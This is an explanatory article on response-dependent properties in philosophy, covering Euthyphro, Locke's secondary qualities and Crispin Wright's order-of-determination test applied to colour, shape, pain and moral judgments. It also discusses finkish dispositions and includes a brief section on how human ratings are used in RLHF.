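# Response-dependent properties and the order-of-determination test

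## What does it mean for a property to depend on our responses?

A response-dependent property is one that a thing has because of how certain subjects, usually people, would react to it under certain conditions. Colours, tastes and smells are the standard candidates, and some philosophers have argued that moral goodness is one too. Shape and number are the usual examples of properties that are not response-dependent. People find out about them by looking and touching, but a square table would still be square if nobody existed. Plato raised the underlying question, and John Locke built part of his theory of perception on a version of the idea. The philosopher Mark Johnston coined the term "response-dependent" in 1989. Around the same time, the British philosopher Crispin Wright was working out a test for telling the two sorts of property apart.

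The difficulty shows up in a pair of sentences:

- A thing is red if and only if it would look red to normal observers in normal conditions.
- A thing is square if and only if it would look square to normal observers in normal conditions.

Yates (2008) sets almost exactly this pair side by side in *Response-Dependence*, a survey of the field. Suppose both are true. (For the second to be true, "normal conditions" has to include walking round the table, because a square table looks like a trapezium from one end.) Each is a biconditional, an "if and only if" statement. It guarantees only that its two sides are both true or both false in every case, and doesn't explain why.

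It seems that the table looks square to observers because it is square and their eyesight is good enough for them to notice. Many people are inclined to explain red the other way round, so that a tomato is red because it looks red to observers. Once it looks red to everyone with ordinary eyesight in ordinary daylight, it is hard to say what further fact about its colour they could all have missed. Wright uses the term "order of determination" for which comes first when judgment and fact agree. Judgments may track the fact, or they may determine it, or at least help to. The inclination to treat red in the second way is not an argument, and many philosophers of colour resist it.

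### Pious because loved, or loved because pious

The oldest version of the question is about the gods and appears in Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*. (The English translation on Perseus uses "holy" where most philosophers now write "pious".) Socrates talks to Euthyphro, who is prosecuting his own father and is confident that he knows what piety is. Euthyphro proposes that the holy is what is dear to the gods. Socrates points out that the gods quarrel. Arithmetic, measuring and weighing settle disputes about number, size and weight, so the gods must quarrel about right and wrong. But then the same act will be dear to some gods and hateful to others, and so both holy and unholy. Euthyphro revises his definition to say that the holy is what *all* the gods love.

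Socrates now asks his question. Do the gods love the holy because it is holy, or is it holy because they love it?

Either answer leaves the repaired statement true. Someone who thinks the gods are excellent detectors of holiness and someone who thinks their love creates it will sort every act in the same way, so neither can refute the other with an example. They disagree about which half of the biconditional explains the other.

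In the dialogue, Euthyphro quickly agrees that the gods love the holy because it is holy, and that a thing is dear to the gods because they love it, just as a carried thing is a carried thing because somebody carries it. Socrates replies that if being holy and being dear to the gods were the same thing, we could swap one for the other, and the gods would love what is dear to them because it is dear to them. Euthyphro has just denied this. So the two differ, even if they always go together, and Euthyphro has named something that happens to the holy without saying what holiness is.

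The argument depends on the first admission, which Euthyphro makes without being given a reason. A more stubborn Euthyphro would have refused, and the modern literature uses this version of him. Wright's "Euthyphro contrast" is between a Socrates who takes the gods to track piety and a Euthyphro who takes them to determine it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities*, neither man explains why his order of determination is correct, and Wright's account is meant to supply that explanation. Wright starts by generalising the biconditional that both men accept, replacing the gods with any subject, piety with any property F, and love with a judgment. The result is what he calls the basic equation: x is F if and only if, were the C-conditions met, a subject would judge that x is F. The C-conditions are the conditions favourable for judging whether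 x is F, such as good light and normal eyesight in the case of colour.

### Locke's powers

Locke asked a similar question about snow, fire and stone. His *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (Project Gutenberg text) defines an idea as whatever the mind perceives in itself, and a quality as the power in a thing to produce an idea. A snowball has the qualities white, cold and round because it can produce those ideas in us. Locke calls solidity, extension, figure, number, and motion or rest primary qualities, which a body keeps however much it is divided. If we cut up a grain of wheat until the pieces are too small to see, every piece still has some size and shape. He calls colours, sounds, tastes and smells secondary qualities. They are "nothing in the objects themselves, but powers to produce various sensations in us", and these powers come from the primary qualities of particles too small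 to perceive.

This is puzzling at first, since Locke has already defined every quality as a power. The distinction depends on the words "nothing but". A snowball's roundness can cause an idea of roundness, but that idea also resembles something in the snowball that is there whether or not anyone perceives it. In the case of white, the snowball has only an arrangement of particles, which is nothing like the look of white. Locke compares this with the power of one body to change another. The sun can bleach wax, and nobody supposes that the whiteness of the wax was in the sun. He thinks the warmth people feel in sunlight is no more in the sun than that whiteness is.

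Locke argues mostly by example. Manna, a substance that people ate, tastes sweet and can cause stomach pain. Everyone agrees that the pain is not in the manna. Yet the manna causes both sensations in the same way, by the size, shape and motion of its particles, so Locke asks why anyone would place the sweetness in the manna and the pain only in the eater. Another example is a basin of water that feels cold to one hand and warm to the other. He says that shape never varies in this way, since no object feels square to one hand and like a globe to the other. The contrast is weaker than he makes it sound, because apparent shape also varies, as it does when a table is seen from one end.

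Locke's example of porphyry, a red and white stone, shows an ambiguity in the theory. He says that porphyry has no colour in the dark, because without light it produces no ideas of colour in anyone, but that it always keeps the texture that gives it the power to produce them. The stone therefore stops being red in the dark if redness is the sensation, but stays red if redness is the power, just as a glass is fragile even when nobody is striking it. Modern writers who see Locke as a predecessor usually take redness to be the power, and they call this kind of standing tendency a disposition. It is less certain that Locke himself held this view. *How to Speak of the Colors* (Johnston 1992) points readers to reasons to hesitate.

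### Properties, concepts and predicates

Johnston's coinage of 1989 carried the idea well beyond the senses; the paper in which he introduced it was about value. He called a concept response-dependent if it depends on, or is interdependent with, concepts of our responses under specified conditions. His 1992 paper has a sharper notion for the central cases. A concept of F is "response-dispositional" when one can know a priori, by reflection on the concepts and without observation, an identity of this form:

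*the property F = the disposition to produce response R in subjects S under conditions C*

The response must involve some mental process, which excludes sweating and digesting. The subjects and conditions must also be described in substantive terms, which rules out "the people who can detect F, whoever they are". Johnston gives the example of a juicy apricot that made him feel sick when he ate it on a rough sea crossing. Juicy apricots had the disposition to produce nausea in him on rough seas. He says that once he had felt the nausea and recognised it as the manifestation of that disposition, he knew the whole nature of the property, though he did not know which other foods had it or what its chemical basis was.

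These definitions refer to both concepts and properties, which are different things. A property is a feature of things in the world, such as the redness of an apple, while a concept is an item of thought. A predicate is a piece of language, such as "... is red", that makes a sentence when a name fills the gap. The predicate expresses the concept and ascribes the property. In the standard example, being water and being H2O are the same property, but a medieval miller had the concept of water without having the concept of H2O. So a fact about how people think of a property need not be a fact about the property itself. Similarly, we can identify a man as "the one who frightens the dog" even though what he is doesn't depend on the dog.

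The three philosophers who have done most with the idea locate the dependence in different places.

Johnston moved from defining response-dependent concepts to defining response-dependent properties. By 1998, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he defined a property as response-dependent if it is a priori and necessary that a thing has the property just when the thing is disposed to produce the relevant response, under the relevant conditions, in all actual and possible subjects. On this definition, the apple's redness itself depends on perceivers.

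Wright takes the response to be a judgment, the act of endorsing what a sentence such as "That apple is red" affirms. He considers nausea, amusement and a thing's merely looking red too thin for subjects like intention, meaning and morality. He asks whether best judgments, the ones people make when the C-conditions hold, determine a concept's extension, the set of things it applies to. He often puts this in terms of truth, asking whether best judgments determine which judgments in the area are true. His own term is therefore "judgment-dependent".

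For Philip Pettit the dependence lies in the link between a concept and the property it stands for. In Pettit (2005), *Response-Dependence Theories*, "red" may well name a purely physical property, such as the proportions in which a surface reflects light of different wavelengths. The way things look to people explains why the word came to name that property and not some other one. It does not make the property what it is. Nor do speakers need any such theory in their heads. Pettit (2003) calls it "surely crazy" to suppose that ordinary people think of redness by way of a prior concept of red sensations and normal observers. (He also extends his claim to far more than colour.)

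Philosophers therefore disagree about whether a result about concepts tells us anything about things. Richard Holton holds that response-dependence belongs to concepts, not properties. Yates holds nearly the reverse, that most of these writers, except Pettit, want to draw a distinction between properties but obscure it by talking about concepts. Simon Blackburn sees little at stake because he thinks properties are only "the semantic shadows of predicates". Ásta (2010) argues in *Siding with Euthyphro* that one can get from a response-dependent concept to the conclusion that people confer the property itself, given certain further assumptions; the water example shows why at least one is needed.

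### Causes, constituents and mistakes

A chair depends causally on the carpenter who made it, because without the carpenter it would not exist. Once it exists, though, its weight and shape do not depend on anyone's opinion of it. Now suppose the chair is fashionable. Being fashionable consists in people admiring the chair and wanting one like it, rather than being an effect of those reactions. This dependence is constitutive, and it is the kind these philosophers mean. We can tell the two kinds apart by holding the chair fixed and changing the people. If tastes change while the chair sits in a storeroom for thirty years, it may become unfashionable even though its weight and shape stay the same.

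A chair that nobody has ever seen is hardly fashionable, but on a response-dependent theory a flower that nobody has ever seen can still be red, as long as it *would* look red to a normal observer in good light. The basic equation is about what a subject would judge, so it can hold of things that no subject ever meets.

The same "would" distinguishes the view from the cruder idea that whatever anyone thinks is right. Someone who buys a navy jacket under a shop's yellow lamps, thinking it is black, has made a mistake, and a philosopher who believes that colours depend on responses can say so, because the jacket would look navy in daylight. People who are colour-blind, inattentive or too far away also get colours wrong. The view rules out only false judgments made under the C-conditions. A belief about shape can be mistaken even when it is formed in the best conditions for looking, because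 the shape was there independently of the looking. All this presupposes a description of the C-conditions that does not amount to "conditions in which people get it right". That trivial description would guarantee that even judgments of squareness were correct, and the four conditions in Wright's test serve partly to rule it out.

### Training on human ratings

Companies that build AI systems face a practical form of the same question, because they train these systems on human judgments. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes the usual method, reinforcement learning with human feedback. Raters rank outputs by some standard, such as how harmful they are. If several people ranked the same output, the developers combine the rankings, for instance by majority rule. They use the result to build a reward model, a second model that can score any output by the same standard.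 They then adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring outputs more likely. If the raters are reporting a quality that an answer has anyway, such as whether it is true, then a rater can be wrong, an expert's rating is worth more than a novice's, and disagreement suggests that somebody has made an error. If the raters' reactions constitute the quality, as they may when the question is whether a joke is funny, the developers mainly have to decide whose reactions count, and a split among raters may itself be informative. Coyne finds that developers rarely make explicit which role they are giving to raters' judgments. Some ratings may neither report a quality nor constitute one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that ratings of identical content ranged from one end of the scale to the other, and suggests that raters may have no real preference about routine answers.

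## How does the order-of-determination test work?

Wright's test is a way of finding out, for one concept at a time, whether people's best judgments settle which things fall under it. He opposes a realist view of language, which he compares to a machine in *Realism, Antirealism, Irrealism, Quasi-Realism*, a lecture he gave in 1987. People built the machine by giving words their meanings, but it now runs by itself. The meaning of a sentence and the state of the world together make the sentence true or false, and nobody's judgment plays a part. If "red" works like this, even the best judge of colour can only report what is already true. Wright wants to know whether there are concepts for which judgment still helps settle what falls under them after the meanings are in place.

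The procedure has three steps:

1. Write a biconditional linking a thing's being F with somebody's judging, under the C-conditions, that it is F.
2. Spell out the C-conditions for F in detail.
3. Check the result against four further conditions. If it satisfies all of them, best judgments determine the extension of F.

For the first step Wright could use the basic equation, on which x is F if and only if, were the C-conditions met, a subject would judge that x is F. He moves the C-conditions to the front instead, which gives the provisional biconditional:

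*If the C-conditions are met, then x is F if and only if the subject judges that x is F.*

He made the change because bringing about the C-conditions can alter the thing in question. For example, a red chameleon in a dark room might turn green when somebody switches on the light.

The provisional biconditional rules out both ignorance and error, but only while the C-conditions hold. If the thing is F, the subject will judge that it is, and if the subject judges that it is F, it is. Both could be true of a perfect detector, so the biconditional alone, like the one about the gods and the pious, leaves open whether the judgments determine which things are F or only track it. The four conditions are supposed to settle that question.

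### The four conditions

Wright's first condition is that the provisional biconditional must be knowable a priori. Anyone who has the concept F must be able to know it by reflection, without investigating how good people are at judging F. The course notes *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* (2004) give two reasons for this. First, facts about lighting, eyesight and opinion do not logically entail anything about what is red. If people nevertheless know the connection without investigation, something has to explain how, and the natural explanation is that the connection is part of the concept. Second, if people could learn the biconditional only from experience, they could conceive of its being false. They could imagine good judges in good conditions all calling a thing F when it was not, which would mean imagining that something other than the judges fixes what is F.

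The second reason is a little hasty. As with water and H2O, what people can conceive mainly shows how they think of F, not what F is.

The second condition, substantiality, excludes C-conditions that amount to "whatever it takes to get F right", because such trivial conditions would guarantee that even judgments of squareness are correct. Wright therefore asks for conditions that are statistically normal, not ideal, since "ideal" would tend to mean "ideal for getting the answer right". Yates turns substantiality into a test in itself. We start with the trivial version of the statement, which anyone can know a priori, replace its conditions with real ones, and check whether the result can still be known a priori. For "square", if the conditions are that the thing is well lit and in plain view and that the subjects are statistically normal, the statement may well be true, but we cannot know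 that by reflection alone.

The third condition, independence, is that the C-conditions must not presuppose any facts about which things are F. If they did, something would have settled those facts before the subject judged, so the judgment could not settle them.

The fourth condition, called the extremal condition, is that there must be no better explanation of why the first three hold than that best judgments determine the extension of F. Without it, a concept could pass the test because people had some guaranteed way of tracking the facts. Unlike the others, this condition requires comparing explanations, so it cannot be checked by inspecting the biconditional alone.

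### Red

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes Wright's C-conditions for colour from his book *Rails to Infinity* (2001). They cover the surroundings and the observer:

- The surface is in full view and good light, fairly still, and not too far away. Good light means the light that is usual outdoors, out of shadow, at noon on a cloudy summer's day.
- The observer knows which object is in question, looks at it attentively, has normal eyesight, is thinking clearly, has the relevant colour concept, and has no doubt that all these conditions hold.

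The list is substantial because nothing on it guarantees a correct answer. It also satisfies independence, since no item mentions the object's colour. The observer does need the concept of red, but people can have that concept without knowing the colour of the thing in front of them. The list need not require the colour to stay the same, because one look is normally enough.

Apriority is harder to establish. The encyclopedia argues that anyone who has the concept of red already knows that, in standard conditions, things are red if and only if they appear red. But it describes this knowledge as what it takes to have the concept of red "conceived as secondary", which comes close to assuming the answer. A better approach is to try to describe a counterexample. Suppose a tomato looks red to every attentive person with ordinary eyesight, under that cloudy noon sky, and yet is not red. A hidden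 red lamp would explain the appearance, but it would also break the C-conditions. A philosopher who identifies redness with a way of reflecting light could say that the tomato is not red because it reflects light differently from the other things we call red. Wright needs competent speakers to reject that answer and say that the tomato is red and has an unusual skin. Many people probably would, though it is not obvious that the concept requires them to.

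The encyclopedia states that colour meets the extremal condition but gives no argument for this. The argument might be that if red meets the a priority condition, we can rule out the obvious rival explanation, that human eyes are good detectors of an independent property. People would have to learn from experience that their eyes were good detectors, and what they learn from experience cannot explain something they know without it. Wright concludes that best judgments determine what is red. The case for this conclusion therefore depends mostly on the a priority condition.

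Borderline shades cause a separate difficulty. Wright (2005), in *Vagueness, Response Dependence and Rule-Following*, describes how competent judges respond to borderline cases of words like "bald" and "red". They hold weak, conflicting opinions rather than agreeing that there is no answer, and the same judge may change sides from one occasion to the next. If two observers both satisfied every item on the list but disagreed about a reddish-orange patch, the provisional biconditional would make the patch both red and not red.

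Wright (1996), in *Response to Commentators*, deals with this by requiring that a best opinion also agree with the other opinions people form in equally good conditions. In a long row of patches running from red to orange, there will then be a last patch that the judges agree is red. The next patch may look exactly the same, but the judges no longer agree about it, so nobody can claim to know that it is red. Wright accepts this consequence. The added requirement doesn't presuppose any facts about colour, so independence is still satisfied, but it does mean that nobody can form a best opinion alone, however good the light.

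### Pear-shaped

Wright's example of a shape is a pear-shaped object. In his 1988 paper "Moral Values, Projection and Secondary Qualities", which the encyclopedia quotes, the C-conditions are that the observer:

- knows which object is in question and knowingly views it in plain sight, from enough different positions, in normal perceptual conditions
- attends fully to these observations
- has normal perception and no other cognitive malfunction
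- has no doubt that all these conditions hold.

The main difference from colour is that the observer must view the object from different positions. One view is not enough to establish a solid shape, since a pear looks round from directly above its stalk. But walking round an object takes time, during which it could change shape. A pear made of soft wax might sag into a lump before the observer reached the back. To exclude such cases, the C-conditions must also require that the object keep the same shape throughout. This requirement presupposes that the object already has a constant shape before anyone has reached a best judgment about it, so the independence condition fails.

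To fix this, Wright suggests that several observers look at the object at the same moment, each from a different side, and pool their reports. If most of them agreed, their verdict could count as the best judgment without any assumption about stability over time.

The repair only postpones the failure, because looks do not have the last word about shape. Suppose twelve people stand round a floor tile and all judge it square, and then a ruler shows that two of its sides are 30 centimetres long and the other two 36. We would trust the ruler. In Wright's words, "operational criteria dominate the visual": the procedures for measuring a shape overrule its appearance. He makes the point precise by taking "approximately square" and substituting what it means in terms of measurement:

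*If the C-conditions are met, then the subject judges that x is approximately square if and only if, were someone to measure the four sides and angles of x correctly, the sides would prove approximately equal and the angles approximately right angles.*

Having the concept of a square does not seem to be enough to know this. Visual judgments of shape agree very well with ruler measurements, but people had to find that out, and Wright calls it a "deep fact of experience". Shape therefore fails the a priority condition, and visual judgments track shape.

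Adding measurement to the C-conditions, so that a best judge is somebody who has used a ruler, does not help shape pass the test. The ruler has to keep its length as the judge carries it from one side to the next, and the tile has to keep its shape, so measuring relies on the same presuppositions that caused the original problem.

One might try to extend the argument to colour, since instruments measure colour too. Wright's defenders can reply that these instruments do not have the same authority. If a colour meter's reading conflicted with everyone's judgment in good daylight, we would probably conclude that the meter needed adjusting. Whether that conclusion is right is the same question that is disputed in the tomato example.

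### Pain

The provisional biconditional for pain needs only one C-condition, namely that the subject has the concepts required to judge that she is in pain. If she has them, she is in pain at a given time if and only if she judges at that time that she is.

Having a concept is a substantial condition, and it doesn't presuppose that the subject is or isn't in pain. The biconditional also looks knowable a priori, because people feel their own pains and don't have to infer them from evidence. So pain meets the first three conditions.

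Wright places the failure at the extremal condition. Judgment and fact always agree here, but a better explanation is that people are directly and infallibly aware of their own pains, so the judgment depends on the pain. Babies support this order, though they are not Wright's example. A newborn presumably has no concept of pain and makes no judgments about it, but nobody concludes that it cannot be in pain.

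The case of pain shows why Wright needs a fourth condition. Good eyesight cannot explain an a priori match between judgments about red and the facts, because people know only from experience that eyesight is reliable. But we can apparently know by reflection that our judgments about pain are reliable, so tracking can explain even an a priori match. These judgments may not be infallible, since someone bracing herself for a hot iron might feel an ice cube and judge for an instant that she was in pain. If such mistakes are possible, the biconditional is false and pain still fails the test, but at an earlier condition.

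Wright also runs the test on intention, where the trouble comes from having to require that the subject is not deceiving herself.

### A culpably insensitive remark

The last case is the judgment "That remark of Jones's was culpably insensitive." Wright's C-conditions, again from the 1988 paper, are these:

- The judge examines Jones's motives, the consequences of the remark, and the consequences Jones could have foreseen, all in context.
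- The judge makes no mistake of logic or of non-moral fact, and takes in every morally relevant consideration.
- The judge gives all this the fullest attention and overlooks nothing relevant.
- The judge is "a morally-suitable subject", someone who accepts the right moral principles, or has the right intuitions or sentiments, "or whatever".
- The judge has no doubt that all these conditions hold.

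Moral properties fail the test because the C-conditions require a morally suitable judge. To decide who is suitable, we have to decide which principles or sentiments are right, and that is a moral question. The C-conditions therefore presuppose moral facts of the kind that the judgments were supposed to determine, so they fail independence. They also fail substantiality, since it is hard to see how a fully informed and attentive judge with all the right principles could get the answer wrong. The condition about morally relevant considerations has a similar defect, because someone has to decide what is relevant. By contrast, an optician can test whether a person's eyesight is normal without first settling the colour of the mailbox outside.

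If Wright deleted the offending item, a callous judge with an excellent grasp of the facts would qualify, and might sincerely find nothing wrong with what Jones said. Nobody could know a priori that such a judge was right. Replacing "suitable" with "statistically normal" raises much the same problem, since few people think that reflecting on the concept of insensitivity is enough to guarantee that the majority is right about it. Wright could instead make the judge's suitability depend on other moral concepts, such as cruelty or respect, so that it doesn't presuppose facts about insensitivity. But the same test would then apply to those concepts, and each would need a suitable judge of its own.

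Wright also denies that moral judgments track independent facts as judgments of shape do. Shape, size and motion interact with one another and with perceivers in many ways, and we can sketch how people came to be good at detecting them, for instance through evolution. He sees "no inkling" of a similar story about moral value. He concludes that comparing morality to either primary or secondary qualities does not help us understand it. Failing the test removes one argument for judgment-dependence, but showing that a judgment tracks anything takes further argument.

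### Does the judgment need content first?

Mark Johnston, quoted in *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge*, raises an objection that applies even to the cases that pass the test. He argues that anyone's belief that P could determine the extension of P "only if the belief that P already has some extension associated with it".

The judgment that a tomato is red either has content or does not. If it does, there is already a condition the tomato must meet for the judgment to be true, and the tomato either meets it or does not. The extension of "red" was therefore fixed before anybody judged. If the judgment has no content, the person hasn't judged anything about the tomato, so the supposed judgment cannot settle its colour.

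Johnston sees two ways out for Wright. One is to use a response that does not involve the concept, such as a bare sensation instead of the judgment that something is red. But this amounts to analysing colour in terms of something simpler, and the course notes describe such analyses as implausible. It would also give up the distinctive feature of Wright's account, that the response is a judgment. The other way out is to drop the claim that determination runs in one direction and say only that the facts and our best opinions about them depend on each other. That is more plausible but much weaker, since it no longer implies that our responses determine the concept's extension.

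Wright's answer, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from his 1992 book *Truth and Objectivity*, is that he is investigating how the judgments of people who already have the concept "red" relate to a thing's being red. He is not offering a reduction, so he is not trying to define "red" for someone who lacks the concept or to replace facts about redness with facts of another sort. The word may therefore appear on both sides of the biconditional, and requiring the subject to have the concept doesn't presuppose that anything other than judgment has fixed its extension.

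Yates distinguishes explaining a concept from saying what the property consists in. Suppose a thing is good if and only if certain people are disposed to judge it good. As an explanation of the concept "good", this account is circular because it uses that concept on both sides. But the second use, inside "judge that", serves to pick out a psychological state. A person's being in that state is a different fact from the thing's being good, so the thing's being good can still consist in it.

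This seems to show that the account is not viciously circular as a definition. It is less clear that the account answers Johnston's complaint that a judgment needs a content before it can play any role in it. Suppose someone judges that a tomato is red. If she is judging that best judges would judge it red, we can ask what those judges are judging, and we never reach anything that a person could look for in a tomato.

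A better reply may start from how people learn the word "red". Teachers point to samples, learners find other things similar, and other speakers correct them. By the time somebody judges that a new tomato is red, this training has given the judgment enough content to be about colour and not shape or ripeness. But Johnston's argument also needs the training to have settled which objects are red, including those nobody has seen, independently of later judgments. That doesn't follow from the judgment having a content, though people who hold a realist view of meaning, on which a word's meaning settles all its applications by itself, will assume it without noticing. The dilemma is therefore strong against someone who accepts this view and also wants colour to be judgment-dependent. It is weaker against Wright, whose 1987 lecture leaves open whether words can have correct and incorrect uses only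 if the realist view is true.

Paul Boghossian has raised a related objection, which applies to the meaning of thoughts but not to colour. He argues that facts about what people's thoughts mean cannot all consist in judgments about those facts, because every judgment already means something.

### Can anyone know a circular equation a priori?

Yates accepts that circularity need not be vicious but finds a different problem with it. He asks what would have to be true for someone to know an equation of this kind by reflection. Suppose the concept of goodness is the concept of a disposition to win people's approval in certain conditions. Then anyone who has the concept can know a priori that a thing is good if and only if those people would be disposed to approve of it in those conditions. They can know this because the right-hand side of the equation spells out the concept on the left.

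Yates argues that the explanation of a priority that works for approval fails when the response is judging that a thing is good. It would require the concept of goodness to be the concept of a disposition to make people judge that something is good, and the concept would then be a part of itself. He sees no other explanation and thinks it likely that all circular equations are a posteriori, which means that people could know them only through experience.

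This matters more for Wright than for most writers because his response is always the judgment that x is F, which makes his biconditionals always circular. If Yates is right, none of them can meet the first condition, and red fails the test along with shape. Yates is criticising the test, and he does not conclude that colour or goodness is independent of us. Being good could still be the same property as being disposed to make people judge a thing good, just as water is H2O, even if nobody could know this by reflection. He suggests that we might do better not to define response-dependence by such biconditionals.

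Yates's argument assumes that an equation can be a priori only if one side gives the content of the other, which isn't true of a priori knowledge in general. Most people would say they know by reflection that nothing is red all over and green all over at once, though being red is not the same concept as not being green. Wright could say that the provisional biconditional for red is a similar truth, which competent speakers can recognise although it does not define the word. He would still need to explain how they recognise it. It is therefore better to read Yates as demanding this explanation than as proving that there is none.

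Pettit offers one explanation. He argues that people learn "red" by following their sensations, and that when they disagree they discount the conditions that reliably produce the disagreement. Anyone who understands this practice can work out that a thing is red exactly when it looks red in conditions that survive such discounting. Yates does not dispute this, but he replies that Pettit's account explains how the claim can be known a priori without supporting the conclusion Wright wanted, since it leaves open whether the property itself depends on anyone.

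### Is a priority too strict?

The philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks Wright should not have required a priori knowability. He objects that so high a standard condemns the anti-realist "to defeat in almost every case", an objection Wright reports and answers in his 1996 replies. Williamson asks how a Stone Age man could have refuted, by reflection alone, the speculation that colour is as fundamental a property as shape and causes our best opinions about colour. If we are now confident that colour is not as fundamental as shape, that seems to be because of physics.

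Wright makes two replies. First, he argues that before we let physics decide whether colours are real, we need some reason to think that physics itself describes an independent world, and he challenges Williamson to say how we could get one if not a priori. Second, he never meant that the Stone Age man could have refuted the speculation. The early users of a word need not have intended it to be judgment-dependent or otherwise. If science did discover that all red things share a single underlying nature, Wright's account would still let us take "red" to name it. Judgment-dependent words differ from others in that people could go on using them in good faith if there turned out to be no such nature.

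The second reply makes the theory more believable, but it also seems to create a problem for Wright. If the Stone Age man could not rule out that colour causes our best opinions about it, then he could not rule out a rival explanation of why those opinions are correct, and the extremal condition is meant to exclude such rivals. He might still have reached the provisional biconditional for red by reflection, but he may have needed the physics to learn that judgment comes first.

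## What if judging a thing changes it?

Many philosophical definitions have the form "x is F if and only if x would get response R if conditions C held". A definition like this fails when bringing about C would change whether x is F. For example, we can't define a sleeping baby as one who would look asleep if somebody switched on the light and bent over the cot, because many sleeping babies would wake up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) credits Robert Shope's 1978 paper with naming this mistake the conditional fallacy. The basic equation has the same form, which is why Wright replaced it with the provisional biconditional. His replacement handles the cases that worried him but makes a much weaker claim.

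### A chameleon in the dark

Suppose a red chameleon is sitting on a green carpet in a dark room. According to the basic equation, it is red if and only if an observer would judge it red were the C-conditions met. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to show how the equation goes wrong:

1. The chameleon is red, so the left side is true.
2. To check the right side, we imagine that somebody turns on a good light and that an attentive observer with normal eyesight looks at the chameleon.
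3. The light makes the chameleon turn green to match the carpet, and the observer judges that it is green.
4. It is therefore false that she would judge it red. The right side is false while the left side is true, so the equation is false.

The equation for green fails in the opposite direction, since the chameleon isn't green in the dark but an observer would judge it green. The observer makes no mistake, so choosing a better one would not help. We also can't say that the chameleon was green all along on the grounds that the best judge would have called it green, because then it would not have changed colour when the light came on.

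Johnston imagines a green chameleon so shy that it blushes red just before anyone can see it. Someone might doubt that anything has a colour in the dark, as Locke did about porphyry, but Johnston also gives a real example that helps with this doubt. The rods in the human eye contain rhodopsin, a chemical that is crimson until light bleaches it, first to yellow and then to transparent. Any light good enough for judging colours will probably bleach it, but people know it is crimson because they can look at it in light too dim to bleach it.

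### Martin's wire and Lewis's repair

The same problem affects attempts to define dispositions. On the simplest definition, a thing has a disposition if it would give the response when it met the stimulus, so a fragile glass is one that would break if struck. The philosopher C. B. Martin refuted this with an imaginary machine, the electro-fink. On the simple definition, a wire is live if and only if current would flow from it to any conductor that touched it. Martin connects his machine to a dead wire, where it detects when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes the wire live for as long as the contact lasts. Current would therefore flow if a conductor touched the wire, so the definition wrongly counts the dead wire as live. If the machine works in reverse, cutting off a live wire at the moment of contact, the definition wrongly counts the live wire as dead.

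In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), Lewis calls a disposition finkish if it would vanish as soon as it was tested. One objection to Martin is that nothing vanishes instantly. If the wire stays live for even a moment after contact, some current flows, and the definition is right after all. Lewis replies that many responses take time. If the response is enough current to electrocute somebody, the reversed machine need only be a circuit-breaker fast enough to cut the current before that much flows.

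Someone could also object that the protected thing no longer has the disposition. Lewis argues against this by imagining a sorcerer who is fond of one fragile glass. The sorcerer does nothing to it, but he is ready to cast a spell that will make it unbreakable if anyone ever strikes it. Lewis thinks a thing's dispositions depend on its intrinsic properties (the ones it has whatever its surroundings) and on the laws of nature. Until the spell is cast, the glass is exactly like the others from the same production line, which are fragile, so it must be fragile too.

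His repair is to hold the basis of the disposition fixed. Slightly simplified, it is this:

*A thing is disposed to respond in way r to stimulus s if and only if it has some intrinsic property B for which this is true: if the thing met s and kept B for long enough, s and B together would cause r.*

For the glass, B is whatever feature of its structure lets a blow shatter it. The sorcerer's spell would remove B, but we imagine that somebody strikes the glass and B stays. The glass then breaks, so it counts as fragile. B has to be intrinsic because otherwise Willie, a weakling with a very large brother, would count as dangerous. Anyone who bothered Willie would get hurt, but the dangerous disposition belongs to his brother. Lewis adds that we can't hold all of the glass's intrinsic properties fixed, because a glass that kept them all when struck could not bend or vibrate, so it would not break.

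If redness is a disposition to look red, the chameleon's redness is finkish, and we can treat it in the same way. Here B is the state of the pigment in the chameleon's skin. If somebody looked at the chameleon in good light and the pigment stayed as it was, the chameleon would look red. So it is red in the dark, which is the right result.

But the chameleon also has a reflex that makes it match the carpet. If somebody looked at it and the reflex stayed in place, it would look green, so Lewis's formula also gives it a disposition to look green. Lewis accepts that one thing can have two opposite dispositions at once. This is harmless for a glass, but a theory of colour should not imply that the chameleon is both red and green all over. Johnston avoids this problem by asking about the chameleon's skin instead of the whole animal, because the psychology that triggers the change is not part of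 the skin.

His own definition is that a thing is disposed to look red if its intrinsic features would cause it to look red, leaving aside three kinds of interference:

- Altering changes the thing before the test, as with the chameleon.
- Masking blocks the response while the disposition remains. Packing inside a fragile glass can stop it from shattering, and a bright orange glow from inside a transparent object can hide its green surface.
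- Mimicking produces the response without the disposition. An angel who finds a gold chalice vulgar might shatter it when somebody drops it, and a ray from green objects might act directly on our brains and make them look red.

Lewis's repair was designed for altering and handles masking less easily. The packed glass keeps its structure when struck and still doesn't break. He answers by making the stimulus more specific, as when we say that a poison kills if swallowed without the antidote. The packed glass would then be disposed to break when struck without packing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a tension between this answer and his argument about the sorcerer. If the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, its dispositions differ from those of an intrinsically identical unpacked glass.

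Some philosophers, including Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen, extend this answer to all the counterexamples and keep the simple definition. They would say the wire attached to the electro-fink is live. This may be tolerable for wires, where "live" can be a technical term, but the same defence of the basic equation would require us to say the chameleon is not red in the dark.

### Putting the conditions first

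Wright's solution is simpler. The provisional biconditional begins "if the C-conditions are met". They are not met while the room is dark, so the biconditional implies nothing about the chameleon's colour then. Once the light is on, the chameleon is green and the observer judges that it is green. "It is red" and "she judges that it is red" are then both false, so the biconditional holds. The chameleon still changes colour, but this doesn't matter because we are comparing the judgment with the colour at the time of judging.

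A provisional biconditional has to mean that judgment and fact would agree in any case where the C-conditions held. The "if" at the front can't be the "if" of elementary logic, which makes "if A then B" true whenever A is false. On that reading, the biconditional would be true of any property whose C-conditions never came about, however little the property had to do with us.

The drawback of this solution is that the provisional biconditional implies nothing about things that nobody judges under the C-conditions. The inside of an uncut watermelon is not in full view or in good light, but most people think that it is already red. The basic equation was at least an attempt to explain how it could be, by appealing to what an observer would judge, but the provisional biconditional offers no explanation. Wright concludes that best judgments determine the extension of "red", but that extension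 includes the insides of watermelons that nobody will ever cut open.

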